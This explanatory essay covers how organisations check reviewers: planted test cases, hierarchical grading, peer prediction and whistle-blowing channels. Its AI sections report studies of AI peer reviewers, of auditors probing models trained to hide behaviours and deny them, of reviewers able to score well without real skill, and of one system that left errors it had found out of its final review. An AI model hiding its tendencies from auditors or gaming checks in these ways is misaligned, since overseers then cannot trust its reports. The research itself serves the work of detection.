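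Some images are easy because they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third had visible flaws or showed implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65 percent of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those projected onto bags.

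If a third of the planted threat images look fake, a screener who finds all of those and 70 percent of the realistic ones scores 80 percent. Recognisable planted cases do more damage when the concern is that reviewers decide cases to avoid being overruled. A reviewer who can spot the planted cases can answer them honestly, please her superior on every other case, and still get a perfect score.

The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would have found every fictional threat. The test would measure false alarms too if it included planted bags that look suspicious but contain nothing dangerous.

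### AI reviewers and planted errors

Researchers test AI reviewers in much the same way. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy to separate good systems from bad ones, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. In the final version, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

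The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, which a careful reviewer would have asked about. If developers trained reviewers only on inserted mistakes, the reviewers could earn high rewards without learning to notice missing information. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble scientists' accidental ones, so a system that finds 71 percent of planted errors may find a very different share of accidental errors.

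In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of varying severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also had the AI reviewers assess clean copies, so that a reviewer couldn't do well by complaining about everything. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10 percent.

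One of the systems was a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews. It found fewer than 3 percent of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field those reviews came from. A larger model might have learned more from them, but learning to write like a human reviewer did not teach this one to find mistakes.

The people who plant errors can also be wrong about what counts as an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a sensible way to check. Reviewers see an original experiment beside an altered version, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder design. They then learn what was altered and judge whether it is a real and consequential flaw. If they often prefer the altered version, the organisation should not penalise anyone for missing the supposed flaw.

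### AI models with known hidden behaviours

An AI auditor looks for hidden tendencies in another model, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Nobody knows all of an ordinary model's tendencies, so researchers test auditors on models they have trained to have particular ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, with 14 different hidden behaviours among them, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

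The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Averaged across its tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. With one of the best tools, which generated many openings for the model to continue, it succeeded 87 percent of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than about 2 percentage points.

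A developer who rewarded auditors for success on the easiest group might therefore select methods that work poorly elsewhere. Real problems may be even harder to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with deliberately planted traits. They could often identify what a model had learned by comparing its internal activity before and after training, even on text unrelated to the trait. They think the narrow training made these traces artificially strong, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated training material as possible.

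Planted cases cannot directly help with questions with no established answer. A disability agency can plant a claim with a forged medical report, but it cannot do the same with a borderline claim, because there is no correct answer that everyone accepts. Examiners who do well on clear cases may still follow the federal reviewer on borderline ones, where independent judgment matters most.

### Spreading a few checks down a hierarchy

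Checks take up much more of a trusted expert's time in large organisations. In an example from de Alfaro and colleagues, each student grades five submissions and needs about an even chance that the instructor also grades at least one of them. The instructor then has to grade 13 submissions in a class of 100 and about 1,300 in a class of 10,000.

The researchers proposed arranging the graders in a tree to avoid this. The instructor grades a few submissions, each of which one student at the top level also grades. Each of those students shares one submission with each of several students at the next level, and so on. Each student's accuracy score depends on the squared difference between her grade and her superior's grade on the submission they share, and she doesn't know which submission that is.

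With five students under each superior, 10,000 students fit into six levels, and the instructor grades only five submissions. All the students do the same job, since superiors grade homework and never other students' reviews.

The argument that this produces honest grades works from the top down. It assumes that the instructor grades truthfully. Top-level students will be compared with a truthful grade, so they do best by grading truthfully. Second-level students can work this out, so they expect truthful grades from the students above them and also do best by grading truthfully. The same reasoning applies at every level below.

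Grading also takes effort. Let H be the cost of grading honestly, D the cost of not bothering, P the penalty for being caught, and K the number of students under each superior. Students have a reason to grade honestly when:

P > K(H − D)

The g/L rule applies here too. A student who skips the work on one submission saves H − D, and there is a 1/K chance that her superior has graded the same submission. With K = 5, the penalty has to be more than five times what she saves.

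De Alfaro and colleagues do not report a trial of the tree. The fall in top grades came from the simpler scheme, in which the instructor checks students directly.

### Where the chain of honesty breaks

The top-down argument requires students to trust everyone above them. Suppose everyone believes that one student in ten at each level gives the maximum grade of 10 to everything, while the rest try to match their superiors. The table shows the grades the rest would give an essay that deserves a 6.

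| Level | Grade that best matches the superior |
|---|---|
| 1 (checked by the instructor) | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 7.6 |

Second-level students expect their superior to give a 6 nine times in ten and a 10 otherwise, which averages 6.4. Third-level students know this and aim higher still. So a little expected laziness at each level adds up to a large error at the bottom, where most of the students are.

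A superior's known quirks cause the same problem. If students know that a particular superior adds a point for neat diagrams, they do best by adding a point too. Random and anonymous assignment helps only against quirks that the superiors don't share.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students also have to know their own level. Only five of the 10,000 students in the example answer to the instructor, so a student who doesn't know her level will assume that her superior is another student. If she expects other students to give top grades, she has reason to do the same.

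Superiors and subordinates might also collude. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied an endless chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can offer to hide it in return for a bribe. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the offender's fine, since the offender would pay a bribe of up to that amount. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations. The next monitor may fail to detect a false accusation, so the fine for making one must be even larger than the reward.

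If a false accuser has at most an 80 percent chance of being punished, a reward of $100 requires a fine of at least $125. The reward for reporting that false accuser must then be at least $125. Ten levels later, the reward exceeds $930. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, selfish monitors in such a chain will never investigate truthfully.

A tree with six levels and an honest instructor at the top needs far fewer of these increases. But students who find out who their superiors are could still agree on grades in advance, so anonymity matters here too.

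### Scoring reviewers against each other

Some schemes work without a trusted answer. Peer prediction rewards reviewers according to how their reports compare with other reviewers' reports, using formulas designed so that honesty is each reviewer's best choice if the others are honest.

The simplest version pays two reviewers when they agree. But they can also agree by calling everything good. A better version subtracts the amount of agreement one would expect by chance:

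Reward = agreement on the same item − agreement expected between different items

For example, suppose half of all essays are good, half are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Each student who reads an essay judges it correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the other students.

| What all the students do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement expected between different essays | Average reward |
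|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Call every essay good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Call long essays good and short ones bad | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Under the formula, students gain nothing by calling everything good, but they get the highest reward by grading on length, which also takes less effort than reading. Gao and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. If reviewers can easily observe some feature of each item, no scheme that relies only on their reports and works without detailed prior knowledge of their evidence can guarantee that honesty gives everyone the highest reward. In layered oversight, that feature could be the answer that everyone knows the superior prefers.

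De Alfaro and colleagues had considered this kind of coordination and thought it implausible, because students whose work would get low grades under an arbitrary rule would object to it. They had also never seen such a scheme in practice. The collusion they saw was simpler, with everybody getting top marks. But reviewers can end up using the same rule without agreeing on one. If they are all in a hurry, they may all judge by length or by what the boss usually likes. The experiments that Gao and colleagues cite had mixed results. In several, people reported honestly under peer prediction, and in one they settled on uninformative answers.

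### Using a few trusted answers alone

Gao and colleagues argue that when trusted checks cover only some items, it is usually better to pay reviewers a fixed amount for each unchecked item than to use peer prediction on those items. They proved that, under fairly natural conditions, this needs no more trusted checks than combining them with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty becomes each person's best choice whatever the others do.

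In the essay example, suppose reading costs a student 0.03, and the instructor scores checked essays with the same formula but uses the correct grade in place of another student's. On checked essays, an honest reader earns 0.30 on average, and a student who grades on length earns nothing. With fixed pay for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile once the instructor checks more than 10 percent of essays. With peer prediction for unchecked essays, students would be better off all grading on length unless the instructor checked more than 56 percent.

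The peer comparison makes matters worse because a student who starts reading loses the reward for agreeing with everyone else. The classroom scheme of de Alfaro and colleagues, which scores unchecked students against their classmates, has the same effect. On the assumptions of their example, giving unchecked students fixed credit instead would lower the necessary chance of a check from 50 to 25 percent. The instructor of a class of 100 could then grade 6 submissions instead of 13.

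De Alfaro and colleagues kept the comparison with classmates partly for fairness. Without it, whether a student's grading affected their own mark would depend on luck. The researchers also expected the comparison to amplify the effect of the instructor's checks, which it can do once most students are honest.

Gao and colleagues' result requires a trusted evaluator whose answers are unbiased, and it ignores the cost of the rewards. When nobody can establish the truth even for a small sample, comparing reviewers with each other may be the only option. Methods that weight raters by how predictable they are, like the one proposed for Community Notes, have the same limitation.

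### Keeping first reports until the truth comes out

The truth sometimes emerges without an audit. For example, a company that an auditor expected to survive may go bankrupt, or a patent that an examiner allowed may fail in court. If the organisation kept the reviewer's original report, it can then score the report against the outcome. But Ye notes that organisations may overwrite or paraphrase early reports, or may not be legally allowed to use them to set pay.

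A final report can leave out something the reviewer noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI systems on 115 scientific papers that each contained one planted error. The best system mentioned the error in 27 percent of its reviews. In some of the failures, it had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. Someone with only the final review would conclude that the system couldn't find the error, and might try to fix the wrong thing. Keeping the log shows at which stage the correct answer was dropped, as does recording a reviewer's first verdict before the superior gives her view.

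Reviewers can also record how sure they are. One common method gives them a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor who thinks a company has a 70 percent chance of surviving expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70 percent, and 0.25 if she says 90 percent to match her partner. Over many cases, this rewards honest doubt without treating every unlucky outcome as a mistake.

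If the truth eventually emerges in 30 percent of cases, delayed scoring works much like an audit with p = 0.3. But the reviewer may have changed jobs by then, and she may care less about a penalty five years away than about her superior's reaction tomorrow. Delayed scoring can also be one-sided. An inventor whose application was refused may give up, so a patent office would still need to check some refusals itself.

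### Letting reviewers disagree safely

A reviewer who thinks her superior is wrong may be able to send the case to someone else. This helps only if the superior can't punish her for it. Anonymity may not be enough, because a superior who faces an investigation can often guess who complained.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem as a game between an organisation, an official who may be corrupt, and a monitor whom the official can threaten. If the organisation acts on every report and never acts without one, the official can tell exactly when the monitor has reported, which makes threats more effective.

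Random investigations can help conceal whether anyone complained. Suppose staff complain about one superior in ten. If the organisation investigates only after complaints, every investigated superior knows that somebody complained. If it also investigates 20 percent of the others at random, the chance that an investigation followed a complaint drops to 36 percent. The extra investigations cost money and inconvenience innocent people, but they also serve as audits.

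When a reviewer disagrees with her superior, the organisation could give the file and both opinions to a third reviewer without saying which opinion came from the superior. It could then record who was right and credit the lower reviewer for correct dissents. If a correct dissent earned her 2 points and a mistaken one lost her 1, she would gain on average by escalating whenever she was more than one-third sure that her superior was wrong. A larger reward would lead her to escalate cases she was less sure about, which would give the third reviewer more work.

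Having such a channel doesn't guarantee that people or AI models will use it. In Ali's experiment, two models had an explicit option to pass a case on, and neither ever did. An organisation can test its own channel with planted cases in which the superior states a view that is clearly wrong. If reviewers accept that view and nobody escalates, the channel isn't working, even if it receives few complaints.
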